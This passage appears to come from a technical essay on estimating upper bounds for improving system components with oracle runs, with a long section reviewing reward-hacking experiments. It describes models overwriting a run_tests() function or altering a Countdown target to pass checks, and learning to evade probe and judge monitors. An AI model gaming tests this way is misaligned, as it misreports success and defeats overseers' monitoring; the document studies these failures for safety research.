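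Brown and colleagues measured this ceiling in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems whose solutions are checked by software tests, the share that a model solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, voting among the answers and scoring them with another model stopped helping after several hundred attempts, even though the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising.

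Stroebl and colleagues argued in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that imperfect checkers impose a much lower limit. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, and the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The accepted answer is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p and f are both 0.1, an accepted answer is right 53% of the time, however many attempts the system may make. With a perfect checker, f is zero and the accepted answer is always right. In formal mathematics, proof-verification software comes close to this, so much of the ceiling is achievable there. For a judgement such as whether an AI agent's plan is honest, nobody has the perfect checker that the ceiling assumes.

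Researchers also have to apply the formula to each problem separately. If a model solves half the problems with probability 0.2 per attempt and never solves the others, its average success rate is 10%. With ten attempts per problem and a perfect checker, it will solve 45% of the problems, but putting the average rate into the formula would give 65%.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Much to Imagine*, compared a real checker with a perfect one on 150 multiple-choice questions about the layout of photographed scenes. For each question, a language model proposed five short camera movements, and a second program rendered what the camera would see after each. Choosing one of the five at random led to the right answer 70.0% of the time, and a vote among the five resulting answers was right 75.3% of the time. When the language model rated the rendered views and used the best set,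 it was right 77.3% of the time. The perfect checker, or oracle, scored 88.0%, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the five movements led to the right answer.

The real checker thus closed about 41% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. But Yu and colleagues instructed the checker to rate how useful the views were without answering the question, while the oracle compared the final answers with the answer key, so the oracle also gets credit for lucky guesses. On a question with two options, five independent guesses include the right one 97% of the time. A perfect judge of useful views might score well below 88.0%.

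### From an average to an upper limit

An upper bound is a claim about the most that a component could add, so the top of the margin of error matters more than the average. In the monitor example, suppose the reviewer treats the 60 actions that both monitors flag in the same way each time. Ground truth then moves 32 of the 100 actions from missed to stopped, and none in the other direction. Let b be the share of cases that ground truth improves, c the share that it makes worse, and n the number of cases. The headroom is b − c, and its standard error is

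√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n].

The standard error of the average paired difference is 4.7 percentage points. A one-sided 95% upper limit lies 1.645 standard errors above the average, so the experimenter could say that perfect flags would add at most about 40 stopped actions per hundred. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 6.4 points and a limit of about 43, so pairing gives a tighter bound from the same data.

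The upper limit matters most when headroom looks small. Correcting the captioning system's language model gained 1.5 points, a net increase of 15 satisfactory captions. If 60 captions became satisfactory and 45 stopped being so, the upper limit would be 3.2 points, more than twice the measured gain. A team deciding whether to abandon work on a component should use the upper limit.

If ground truth changes no outcomes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. A common substitute sets the 95% upper limit at 3/n, where n is the number of cases tested. In the study of knowledge-editing benchmarks, a perfect router did no better than a fixed rule on 1,689 questions. The 95% upper limit on a perfect router's gain on new questions of the same kind is therefore 3/1,689, or about 0.2 percentage points.

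These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) could not assume this in *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval*. Their system matches facts in financial reports to a list of 17,388 accounting concepts. A table contains about 21 facts on average, and an unusual table can affect all of them at once. They therefore used a bootstrap that drew whole tables and passages at random, with replacement, and calculated the difference between two methods on the same draw. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

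Ma and colleagues replaced the search method in their system and measured the change in a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. The score changed by +0.008 in one case and −0.012 in another, and both intervals included zero. From the ends of the intervals, they concluded that no replacement changed the score by more than 0.031, not that the search method made no difference. For comparison, their system and a simpler one differed by 0.087. When an oracle run shows little apparent headroom, the ends of its interval likewise limit how large the gain could be.

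Results also vary by chance between training runs. In Lin's experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, a method for deciding after each round which version of the model to keep seemed to beat ordinary training by 14.1 points across three seeds. Adding two more seeds reduced the advantage to about 2 points, because a single good run had produced most of the initial gain.

Pairing by seed helps here too, but it can't make up for having few runs. On a smaller model, the same method improved the final success rate by 11.1, 10.2, 1.7 and 1.7 points on four seeds and lowered it by 1.6 on the fifth. Lin's bootstrap interval for the average gain is 0.4 to 8.9 points. A standard t interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five numbers, is about −2.4 to 11.7. Someone using these runs to set a ceiling on the method's average gain should quote 11.7 points.

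With three seeds, this kind of bootstrap can't give a meaningful upper limit. In another of Lin's comparisons, the differences were −11.3, +2.7 and +3.7 points, and the 95% interval ran from −11.3 to +3.7, the lowest and highest values observed. This always happens with three different values, because a random resample picks the highest value all three times in 1 of 27 draws, or 3.7% of the time, and the interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end. The same is true of the lowest value. A funder who took 3.7 points as the ceiling would be assuming that no run could do better than the best of these three. The one-sided t limit for the same data is about 12.5 points.

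### How careful studies word the claim

A confidence limit accounts only for chance, so the wording of the result has to cover everything else, above all which component the oracle replaced and what stayed fixed. Ma and colleagues got very different ceilings from two oracles on one system. Their system asks a language model for two interpretations of a fact, searches with both and merges the results. It ranked the right concept first for 18.5% of facts. That figure rose to 95.5% when the researchers searched with the right concept's own name and definition, but only to 22.2% when an oracle chose the better of the system's two interpretations.

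The headroom is 77 points or 3.7 points, depending on the oracle. The first oracle shows that the search index can find the right concept if someone supplies its description, but writing that description requires having solved most of the problem. The second shows the gain from always choosing the better of two existing interpretations. Ma and colleagues describe it as a bound on choosing from this fixed set, "rather than an upper bound on FHS in general" (FHS is their system).

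Even that narrower wording may be slightly too strong. The oracle uses only one interpretation, while the real system merges two, so a better way of merging could in principle beat it. The oracle also chooses the interpretation that ranks the right concept highest, but another language model then picks the final answer from the ranked list. Accuracy after that step rose only from 25.5% to 26.2%, and an oracle that chose according to the final answer might have gained more.

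Yu and colleagues are similarly careful about two oracles they added to a trained version of their system, which scored 77.3% without them. Deciding perfectly whether to render extra views raised the score to 88.0%, and also choosing perfectly among the views raised it to 95.3%. The researchers call these gains "conditional headroom" and deny that they are "a unique causal decomposition or a model-independent upper bound". They also warn that the results are point estimates from 150 questions. The first gain, 10.7 points, corresponds to 16 questions. If the oracle corrected those 16 answers and spoiled none, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the gain would be roughly 15 points.

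Their paper also shows why such qualifications are needed. An earlier test with a fixed procedure for rendering views put the ceiling for perfect selective use at 75.3%. The trained system later scored above this ceiling with three of the four language models that Yu and colleagues used to answer the questions. The ceiling did not apply to that system because it planned its own camera movements, and Yu and colleagues restrict the 75.3% figure to the original procedure.

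Chen recommends that routing studies state whether the choice comes before or after the answers, how many model calls each method may make, how the researchers marked the answers, and what they assumed about the independence of errors. A similar claim about the monitor and reviewer might read: "On these 100 harmful actions, with the reviewer unchanged, replacing the monitor's yes-or-no flags with correct ones stopped 32 more actions (one-sided 95% upper limit: 40)."

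## How much does a perfect reward-hacking monitor buy?

*Steering RL Training*, the December 2025 LessWrong post on training with a perfect monitor, follows most of the steps above. It compares oracle runs, a floor run and two degraded oracles with monitors that a developer could deploy. The monitor in this experiment changes what a model learns instead of passing cases to a reviewer, so the end metrics are how often the model cheats after training and how well it programs.

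### The loophole

Aria Wong, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that defining a function with the same name in its answer would replace the real one. The model could therefore pass by writing a test function that did nothing, or one that printed results without checking them.

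The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning. At each step, it wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and another 0.5 for using the right format. The training algorithm then made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average for their problem, and less likely to write answers like those that scored below it.

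An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. With the loophole open and no intervention, it learned to hack after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of its answers to test problems, and in another 14% it overwrote the tests even though its solution was correct. The same training without the loophole produced almost no hacking. Since the 79% comes from the floor run, no monitor could reduce hacking by more than 79 percentage points in this setting.

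### Penalties and screening

The researchers tried two uses of a monitor, a penalty and screening. The penalty subtracted 3.0 from the reward of every flagged answer, which cancels the reward for passing. Screening dropped flagged answers from the training step, so they had no influence on the model.

The researchers tested each use with five monitors. The first was ground truth, and the next two were ground truth with labels flipped at random to make them 90% and 70% accurate. The fourth was a probe on the model's activations, trained on hacks and honest answers from a separate set of problems. The fifth was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted with descriptions of common ways to cheat. Each combination of use and monitor had three training runs, for a total of 30 runs with a monitor. The project's funding request on Manifund, *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training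 interventions*, puts the total compute cost at $7,909.

Ground truth with penalties reduced hacking to about 0%, while screening with the same labels left 0.9%. The ceiling for a perfect monitor therefore depends on how its labels are used. Screening denies hacks a reward but doesn't make them less likely, and it lets through attempts to overwrite the tests if those attempts don't meet the strict definition of a hack.

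Other results suggest that screening is less reliable than penalties, despite the difference of only 0.9 points here. Across all five monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. Chance alone would produce a split at least this unfavourable to screening about one time in six. A larger experiment by the same researchers provides stronger evidence. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used ten runs per condition and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Hacking took over in four of the ten runs that screened with ground truth. If the true failure rate is 40%, three runs in a row will succeed 22% of the time, so the good result in 2025 may have been luck. The longer training may also have given hacking more time to spread.

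Screening can fail in another way when the monitor raises many false alarms. In one of the 2025 runs, the probe eventually screened out more than half of all answers. The few hacks it missed then made up a large share of what was left, and they soon dominated the training. But screening did less damage to programming ability. With equally accurate monitors, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems (95% interval: 0.3 to 4.3). The better use of the monitor depends on how much a developer cares about each end metric.

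### Better than the reference

With ground truth labels, both penalties and screening produced models that solved more test problems than the model trained without the loophole. The researchers had planned to judge programming ability against that model because it never had a chance to cheat, and so seemed to represent the best that any monitor could achieve.

The researchers were surprised and offered two possible explanations. The model may waste effort on something like test-overwriting even when no loophole exists, or hacking may go together with poor reasoning, so that discouraging hacking also improves reasoning. Under either explanation, the monitor would supply useful information that loophole-free training lacks. The loophole-free reference would then be a different training procedure, not an upper bound, and a monitored run could beat it.

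The effect may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers reported p-values below 0.01, but they calculated them by averaging each problem's results over the three runs and comparing the averages across problems. This test accounts for chance in the choice of problems but not for chance differences between training runs, which were considerable. A later paper with the same kind of coding environment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reports only that its best interventions performed comparably to loophole-free training.

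### An 80% probe and a 90% oracle

With penalties, the probe reduced hacking to a rate that rounded to 0%, with no run containing more than three hacks out of 51,200 answers. It did so even though it classified only 80% of answers correctly during training. Ground truth degraded to 90% accuracy did worse, with 15% hacking on average.

This result is consistent with the upper bound, because the probe beat only a degraded oracle. Full ground truth also reached about 0% hacking, so the probe had no measurable room to improve on this metric. But the result contradicts a common way of using degraded oracles, which is to plot the end metric against the oracle's accuracy and use the curve to predict how a real component of a given accuracy will perform. That method would have predicted more than 15% hacking for the probe.

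Part of the explanation may be chance. Most runs either stayed close to zero or rose to between 40% and 60% hacking, and the 15% average comes from a single failed run out of three. If the two monitors were equally reliable and exactly one of the six runs failed, it would be one of the 90% runs half the time. Three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The results with the 70% oracle also suggest that chance played a part, because none of its penalty runs rose above 20% hacking even though it made three times as many errors as the 90% monitor.

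The accuracy figure is also misleading. In a run with almost no hacks, nearly every answer is honest, so 80% accuracy means that the probe flagged one honest answer in five. We can infer almost nothing from it about how many hacks the probe would catch. Similarly, the judge's accuracy fell to about 50% during training, but it flagged 85–95% of hacks, and none of its penalty runs rose above 20% hacking either. The false alarms did harm programming ability. Across the penalty runs, the correlation between a monitor's accuracy and the final share of problems solved was 0.75, but the researchers found no significant relationship between accuracy and hacking.

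### Why the 90% run failed

The post traces the failed run step by step. After about 50 steps, a few hacks escaped the monitor and earned the full reward. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of all answers, and their average reward had settled at the value that the error rate implies. The monitor caught 90% of them, which left only the 0.5 for format. The other 10% kept the full 3.5:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

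An honest wrong answer earns 0.5, so training favoured hacking over failing honestly. (The true gap was wider, because the random flips also penalised one honest wrong answer in ten, which lowers their average to 0.2.)

Training compares each answer with the others to the same problem, which makes each hack the monitor misses more harmful. Suppose the model can't solve a problem and writes 15 honest wrong answers and one hack. If the monitor catches the hack, all 16 answers earn 0.5, so the model learns nothing from them. If the monitor misses it, the hack earns 3.5 while the average is 0.69, and training strongly reinforces it.

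Wong and colleagues later made a different comparison, which seems to give the opposite answer. By the time hacking breaks out, the model solves about 35% of the problems it attempts honestly. With the 90% monitor, an honest attempt then earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

on average, which is more than 0.8. Both calculations are right. Hacking is a bad policy over all problems and a good one on the problems that the model can't solve. To find where the balance tips, let t be the monitor's true positive rate, q the share of honest answers that it flags, P the penalty and s the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. A hack earns 3.5 − tP and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − qP, so hacking pays whenever

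s < 1 − (t − q)P/3.

The table applies this to randomly flipped labels, with the penalty of 3.0 that the researchers used.

| Accuracy of labels | Reward for a hack | Reward for an honest attempt at 35% success | Hacking pays if success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | 100% |

The size of the penalty is a downstream setting, and the researchers kept it fixed for all the monitors. They note that a penalty of 4.0 would have cut the average reward for a hack in the failed run to −0.1. By the formula above, any penalty over 3.75 would make hacking worse than an honest wrong answer with the 90% labels. With the 70% labels, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5, and with coin-flip labels, no penalty would be large enough. A larger penalty also punishes honest answers more when the monitor is wrong.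 Even so, some of the damage that the researchers attribute to lower accuracy comes from not re-tuning the penalty.

Even a perfect monitor would not deter hacking if the penalty were re-tuned too low. With a penalty of 1.5, a hack that is always caught would still earn 2.0, more than the 1.55 for an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues found that penalties of this size did nothing to stop hacking when they used real monitors.

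### Random errors and real errors

The arithmetic doesn't explain why the probe succeeded. If the probe caught every hack and flagged 20% of honest answers, then t − q was 0.8, the same as for the 90% labels. In the earlier release decision, flags with random errors were as useful as a probe with the same error rates. In training, it also matters which answers the monitor gets wrong, because the model can change which answers it writes.

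Random errors fall on all answers alike, whatever the model does, but a real monitor's errors follow a pattern. The honest answers that a probe flags may resemble hacks, perhaps because the model is partway towards overwriting the tests. If so, penalising those answers would discourage the steps that lead to hacking, so the false alarms would help. The researchers suggest something like this, that the probe detects precursors of reward hacking, but they hadn't tested it.

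Patterned errors can also be much worse than random ones. In the larger 2026 experiment, most runs with a real probe or judge ended in hacking, and labels randomly flipped to 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than either monitor. The model learned to write hacks that the real monitors missed, which it can't do when the errors are random.

However, the researchers trained the 2025 probe on hacks from the same environment, while the standard 2026 probe learned from general examples of deception. The 2026 probe caught only 51% of hacks in a test set and flagged 9.6% of honest answers. Its accuracy was 76%, but its t − q was 0.41, about the same as for labels that are right 70% of the time. By the arithmetic above, hacking would have had a higher expected reward than answering honestly on any problem the model solved less than 59% of the time, even if the model had never learned to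 evade the probe. The judge in that experiment had 86% accuracy and a t − q of 0.64, so it should have clearly outperformed the 70% labels. It didn't, which is better evidence that patterned errors do harm. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the environment, as in 2025, it suppressed hacking again.

A curve drawn from randomly degraded ground truth therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a real monitor of the same accuracy will achieve, and nobody has a method for predicting from tests done before training whether the real monitor will do better or worse than the curve. An experimenter could get a closer estimate by copying a real monitor's errors, for example by flipping labels mostly on the kinds of answers that the monitor gets wrong, but the copy would be out of date once the model began to write different answers.

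### An environment built to expose the true reward

The LeetCode experiment depends on having real tests that the model can't touch. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which the true answer is exact and takes almost no computation. The task is the game Countdown, where a player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both.

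The training reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which the researchers keep out of ordinary training, is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A hack earns the training reward but not the true reward. In one example, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. The model failed to reach 57, found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175.

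Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. For the other six, a perfect monitor would have had nothing to prevent. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to be hacks, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hacked on more than 96% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked at all. The maximum reduction in hacking from a monitor thus ranged from almost nothing to 96 percentage points, depending on the model and on a small fraction of its earlier training data.

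Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model. Penalties that took away 25%, 50% or 75% of the reward for a hack all reduced hacking to below 20%, and the model kept getting better at the real task. Larger penalties worked better, as expected, since even the largest left a reward of 0.25 for a hack, compared with zero for an honest failure. Adding a stern instruction not to tamper with the tests stopped the hacking, but the share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero.

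The researchers got the best result by using ground truth earlier, to remove the hacks from the fine-tuning data, and then running reinforcement learning with no penalty. Hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy. Testing ground truth only in the reward would have underestimated how much correct labels could help this model.

In this environment, a perfect monitor also needs little computation. A model can hack only by editing something it shouldn't, so a program that compares the files before and after will catch every hack. The penalty needs only this comparison. Filtering the fine-tuning data requires checking the true reward once for each example, and training directly on the true reward requires checking it for every answer the model writes. A developer could therefore build the monitor assumed in the oracle run, but only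 because the hacks here are so overt.

Khalifa and colleagues lacked that certainty when they tested the models outside the environment, on a standard set of programming problems called HumanEval. They had to rely on a language model to identify hacks, which agreed with human labels on 75–97% of answers. By this measure, the penalties reduced hacking from 38% to 15% of the answers that passed the visible tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares such judges with hidden tests and with detection of edited test files on another set of programming problems. It reports that the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added little.

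### One small model and one loophole

The coding results come from a single model with four billion parameters, which wrote its answers without reasoning first. One user of the code wrote on the Manifund page that "it replicates", but another person who ran it without any intervention saw almost no hacking and asked the researchers what had gone wrong.

The result also depends on how hard the problems are. Wong and colleagues found that hacking took over in every unmonitored run on their standard problems, of which the model could solve about 20% at the start. On an easier set, of which it could solve 49% at the start, hacking took over in only 60% of runs. Honest attempts earn more reward on easier problems, so hacking has less of an advantage and there is less to gain from a monitor.

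The 2026 experiment added two environments with other kinds of hack. In one, the model answers medical questions and earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the other, it writes short biographies and can raise its score by filling them with invented details. After several improvements to the training setup, a judge reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points in the medical environment and 86.2 in the biography environment. An improved probe reduced it by 22.4 points in the medical environment but only 9 in the biography environment. Ground truth is also less certain in these environments because language models supply the labels. In small checks, people agreed with the labels 96% of the time for medical answers and 88.5% of the time for facts in biographies.

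Real training environments contain many loopholes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The easiest requires only a particular string in a comment. One of the hardest requires the submitted code to alter the inputs that the test program uses to compute the expected outputs. A monitor that is perfect for one kind of exploit might miss the rest, and the LeetCode experiment can't show how much would be gained from a monitor that is perfect for all of them.

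Developers can also prevent hacking without a monitor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a change to training that discourages the model from altering how it processes the prompt but leaves it free to change its answers. On three tasks where ordinary training led to hacking rates of up to 100%, this method kept the rate below 3%, and the models solved at least as many problems as before. After this method, a perfect monitor could reduce hacking on those tasks by less than three more percentage points.

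## What happens when components depend on one another?

After the training change described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, a perfect monitor had very little left to prevent. Improving one part of the system had removed nearly all the headroom of another. Improving one component can also increase the headroom of others. An oracle run therefore measures a component's headroom only with the other components as they are now.

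### Joint and separate gains

Let G(A) be the gain in the end metric from replacing component A with ground truth, and G(A, B) the gain from replacing A and B in the same run. The interaction of the two components is

I(A, B) = G(A, B) − G(A) − G(B).

In the example with 100 harmful actions, the monitor flags 60% and the reviewer stops 80% of those it sees. A perfect reviewer would stop all of those it sees. The table shows how many actions each combination stops.

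| | Present reviewer | Perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Present monitor | 48 | 60 |
| Perfect monitor | 80 | 100 |

A perfect monitor alone stops 32 more actions, a perfect reviewer alone stops 12 more, and the two together stop 52 more. The interaction is 52 − 32 − 12 = 8. These are the eight actions that the monitor misses and the reviewer would have let through anyway (100 × 0.4 × 0.2), so stopping them takes both improvements. Once the reviewer is perfect, the monitor's headroom is 40 instead of 32.

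Interaction is negative when two components do the same job. Suppose filters A and B both check every action, and a harmful action gets through only if both miss it. Filter A misses 20% of harmful actions and filter B misses 30%, so if their misses are independent, 6% get through. Perfecting either filter alone removes all 6 percentage points, and perfecting both removes the same 6, so the interaction is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 percentage points. Adding the separate gains would give 12 percentage points, twice the largest possible gain.

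The double counting happens whether or not the filters' misses are independent. A perfect version of either filter catches everything both now miss, so the interaction always equals minus the joint miss rate. Independence affects only the size of that rate. For these two filters, it could be anywhere from zero, if they never miss the same action, to 20%, if filter B misses everything filter A misses.

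The captioning system had a small positive interaction of 1.6 points. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found much larger negative interactions in pipelines of language-model agents. The main pipeline had four stages, which extracted the facts from an arithmetic problem, set up the calculation, computed it and formatted the answer. Each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's message. The researchers put a wrong intermediate result into the first message and tested whether showing the later stages the original problem helped.

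With the model Phi-4, removing the fault raised accuracy from 19% to 83% when the later stages received only messages, and from 58% to 83% when they also received the problem. The gain was 64 percentage points in the first pipeline and 24 in the second, an interaction of −40. (Bu and colleagues report it with the opposite sign.) With the problem available, the later stages could correct much of what the first stage had got wrong, so fixing the first stage helped less.

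The interaction was only −9 points with Qwen3-14B and −5 with Llama-3.1-8B, and both intervals included zero. But Bu and colleagues warn that there could still be an interaction, because the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting one on those two models only if it was at least 16 to 18 points. In a pipeline with three stages instead of four, the intervals excluded zero for all four models they tested. The interaction may therefore be quite different in different pipelines for the same task.

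### Delays in a processor

Computer engineers met this problem when processors began to do many things at once, making it hard to tell what caused a delay. *Using Interaction Costs for Microarchitectural Bottleneck Analysis* (Fields, Bodík and colleagues, 2003) defines the cost of an event as the time a program would save if the event were ideal, for example if the processor always found its data in the cache, its small store of fast memory. The interaction cost of two events is the time saved by idealising both, minus the sum of the times saved by idealising each alone.

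Suppose a program waits for two simultaneous cache misses, each lasting 100 clock cycles. Removing one miss saves nothing, because the program still waits for the other. Removing both saves 100 cycles. An engineer who tested one miss at a time would conclude that neither matters, but the interaction cost is +100 cycles.

Now suppose that one miss can't begin until the other finishes, while the processor does 100 cycles of arithmetic in parallel. The program takes 200 cycles. Removing either miss saves 100 cycles, and removing both still saves 100 because the arithmetic takes that long anyway. The interaction cost is −100, and the engineer should fix whichever miss is easier.

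Fields and colleagues call the positive case parallel and the negative case serial, but the reverse holds for filters and reviewers. Speeding up a program can require speeding up every path, because the program finishes only when its slowest path does. With filters, one perfect filter is enough, because a harmful action has to get past all of them.

The researchers used interaction costs to choose what to improve in a simulated processor whose fastest cache took four cycles to respond instead of the usual one or two. They treated the cache's speed as fixed and looked for another part whose improvement would make up for the delay. On most of the 12 test programs, the slow response had its largest negative interaction with the instruction window, which limits how many instructions the processor can have in progress at once. They had expected a negative interaction between the slow response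 and cache misses, but it was very small.

That result implies that a larger window will help more when the cache is slow, and simulations confirmed this. In one comparison, doubling the window from 64 to 128 instructions gave a speedup of 9% with a four-cycle cache and 6% with a one-cycle cache. The window had a positive interaction with wrong guesses about which instructions would come next, so Fields and colleagues concluded that a larger window would do little to reduce the time lost to those guesses.

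### What a claim about "ever" requires

The claim that no better monitor will ever add more than 32 stopped actions covers future pipelines, in which the other components will be different. Let s stand for the state of all the other components, and s₀ for their present state. With c₀ as the present monitor and c* as ground truth, the monitor's headroom in state s is

H(s) = M(c*, s) − M(c₀, s).

The oracle run measures H(s₀). A claim about "ever" needs the largest headroom in any state that the other components might reach:

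H_max = max over s of H(s).

In the monitor example, the headroom is 40r, where r is the share of flagged harmful actions that the reviewer stops. It is largest when r is 1, so H_max is 40. The present headroom of 32 is close to that because the reviewer already stops 80% of flagged actions. With a reviewer who stopped only 20%, the oracle run would have given a headroom of 8, a fifth of the maximum.

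Each filter has the most headroom when the other is at its worst. Filter A's headroom is currently 6 percentage points, which is 20% of filter B's miss rate. It falls to zero if filter B becomes perfect and rises to 20 points if filter B stops working. Filter B could get worse if it relies on reading a model's written reasoning and later models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A developer who had stopped work on filter A because it had little headroom would then regret the decision. The range of s therefore has to include states worse than the present one and components that nobody has built yet.

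The other components may even be unnecessary. With Qwen3-14B, removing the fault from Bu and colleagues' four-stage pipeline raised accuracy from 21% to 57%, but a single direct request to the same model, without the pipeline, reached 83%.

Nobody can test every state, but in simple pipelines a finite set of states is enough to find the largest H(s). In both examples, the end metric is linear in the quality of each component when the rest stay fixed. H(s) is then also linear in the quality of each other component, so it reaches its maximum with each of them at its best or its worst. The experimenter therefore only has to test the combinations of these extremes. For a pipeline of n components, this gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, with two runs in each.

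The shortcut fails when a component's value depends on a decision that switches at some threshold. In the earlier release decision, a perfect probe is worth min(100p, 5(1 − p)) compared with no probe, where p is the probability that a model is unsafe. Suppose another component, such as safety training, determines p. The probe is worth nothing at p = 0 and p = 1, because the developer already knows what to do. Its value peaks at about 4.8, when p is about 4.8%, so an experimenter who tried only the two extremes would measure no benefit from the probe.

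### Perfect reliability in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of an accident from a model of how a plant's parts and operators can fail. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined two measures for use with such models. The first, risk reduction worth, is equivalent to an oracle run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines it as the decrease in risk if a feature of the plant "were assumed to be made perfectly reliable". Analysts can state it as a difference or a ratio.

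The other measure, risk achievement worth, is how much risk would increase if the feature always failed, as in a floor run. Vesely and colleagues recommended using risk reduction worth to choose which features to improve, and risk achievement worth to choose which features to keep reliable through testing and maintenance.

The filter example shows why both measures are useful. Currently, 6% of harmful actions get through. Perfecting either filter would lower this to zero, so the filters have the same risk reduction worth. But if filter A always failed, 30% would get through, five times as many as now. If filter B always failed, 20% would get through, a little over three times as many. A funder choosing which filter to improve would see no difference between them, but an operator should take more care to keep filter A working.

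The NRC glossary also describes Fussell–Vesely importance, which is the share of the present risk that would disappear if one failure never happened. This share is 100% for each filter, so the two shares add up to 200%.

All these measures change one part and leave the others as they are. An earlier revision of the NRC guidance on changes to a plant's licence warns that the resulting rankings apply to individual contributors, not to combinations of them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises the NRC, made the same point in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). Parts that are insignificant individually may be significant as a group, and some decisions affect whole groups.

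For example, suppose a cut in maintenance doubled each filter's miss rate. Doubling one rate lets 12% of harmful actions through instead of 6%, and doubling both lets 24% through. Each doubling alone adds 6 percentage points, but the two together add 18.

The committee also criticised analysts' cut-offs. In some applications, a part could count as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely importance was above 0.005 and the risk would more than double if the part were always failed. The committee wrote that nobody knew how the choice of cut-offs related to the frequency of core damage. Both the committee and the NRC guidance favoured recalculating the whole plant's risk for each decision, and using importance measures where that was too difficult.

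### Trying every combination

A factorial design tests every combination of current and perfect components. For n components it takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 8 for three components and 1,024 for ten. Replacing ten components one at a time takes 11 runs, including the baseline. Replacing each pair as well brings the total to 56 and leaves out only the interactions among three or more components.

Ng's ceiling analysis follows one path through the full table, perfecting one component after another. The order affects how much credit each component gets. If the monitor is perfected first, it gets 32 and the reviewer gets 20. If the reviewer is perfected first, it gets 12 and the monitor gets 40.

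Fields and colleagues avoided most of the runs. They recorded which steps of a program had to wait for which others, removed the delays of interest from this record and recalculated the finishing time. Estimates from a version designed to work from samples taken on real hardware differed from full simulations by 11% on average. The method is hard to copy with language models, because a changed input can change everything a model writes afterwards.

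Interactions are also harder to measure precisely than separate gains. In terms of the four runs,

I(A, B) = M(A*, B*) − M(A*, B) − M(A, B*) + M(A, B),

where a star marks a perfect component. If the result of each run has an independent error with variance σ², a component's headroom has variance 2σ² and the interaction has variance 4σ². An experimenter therefore needs twice as many repetitions to measure an interaction with the same precision. The interaction may also be much smaller. To detect the interaction of 8 in the monitor example as reliably as the headroom of 32, an experimenter would need 32 times as many repetitions.

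### What Shapley values hide

A component's Shapley value is the gain from perfecting it, averaged over all the orders in which the components could be perfected. Lloyd Shapley introduced the measure in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, a 1981 report for the NRC, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip examined how such game-theoretic values relate to reliability measures.

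In the monitor example, the monitor's Shapley value is (32 + 40)/2 = 36 and the reviewer's is (12 + 20)/2 = 16. They add up to the joint gain of 52, so nothing is counted twice. But the monitor's 36 is an average of its headroom today and its headroom with a perfect reviewer, not its headroom in either state. Because a Shapley value averages headrooms in different states, it is usually lower than the highest of them and should never serve as an upper bound.

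The average can also make very different situations look the same:

| Relation between A and B | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Same job | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | −6 |
| Useless without each other | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | +6 |

A funder should pay for only the cheaper of A and B if they do the same job, but for both or neither if each is useless without the other. The Shapley values are 3 in every row, so they don't distinguish these cases.

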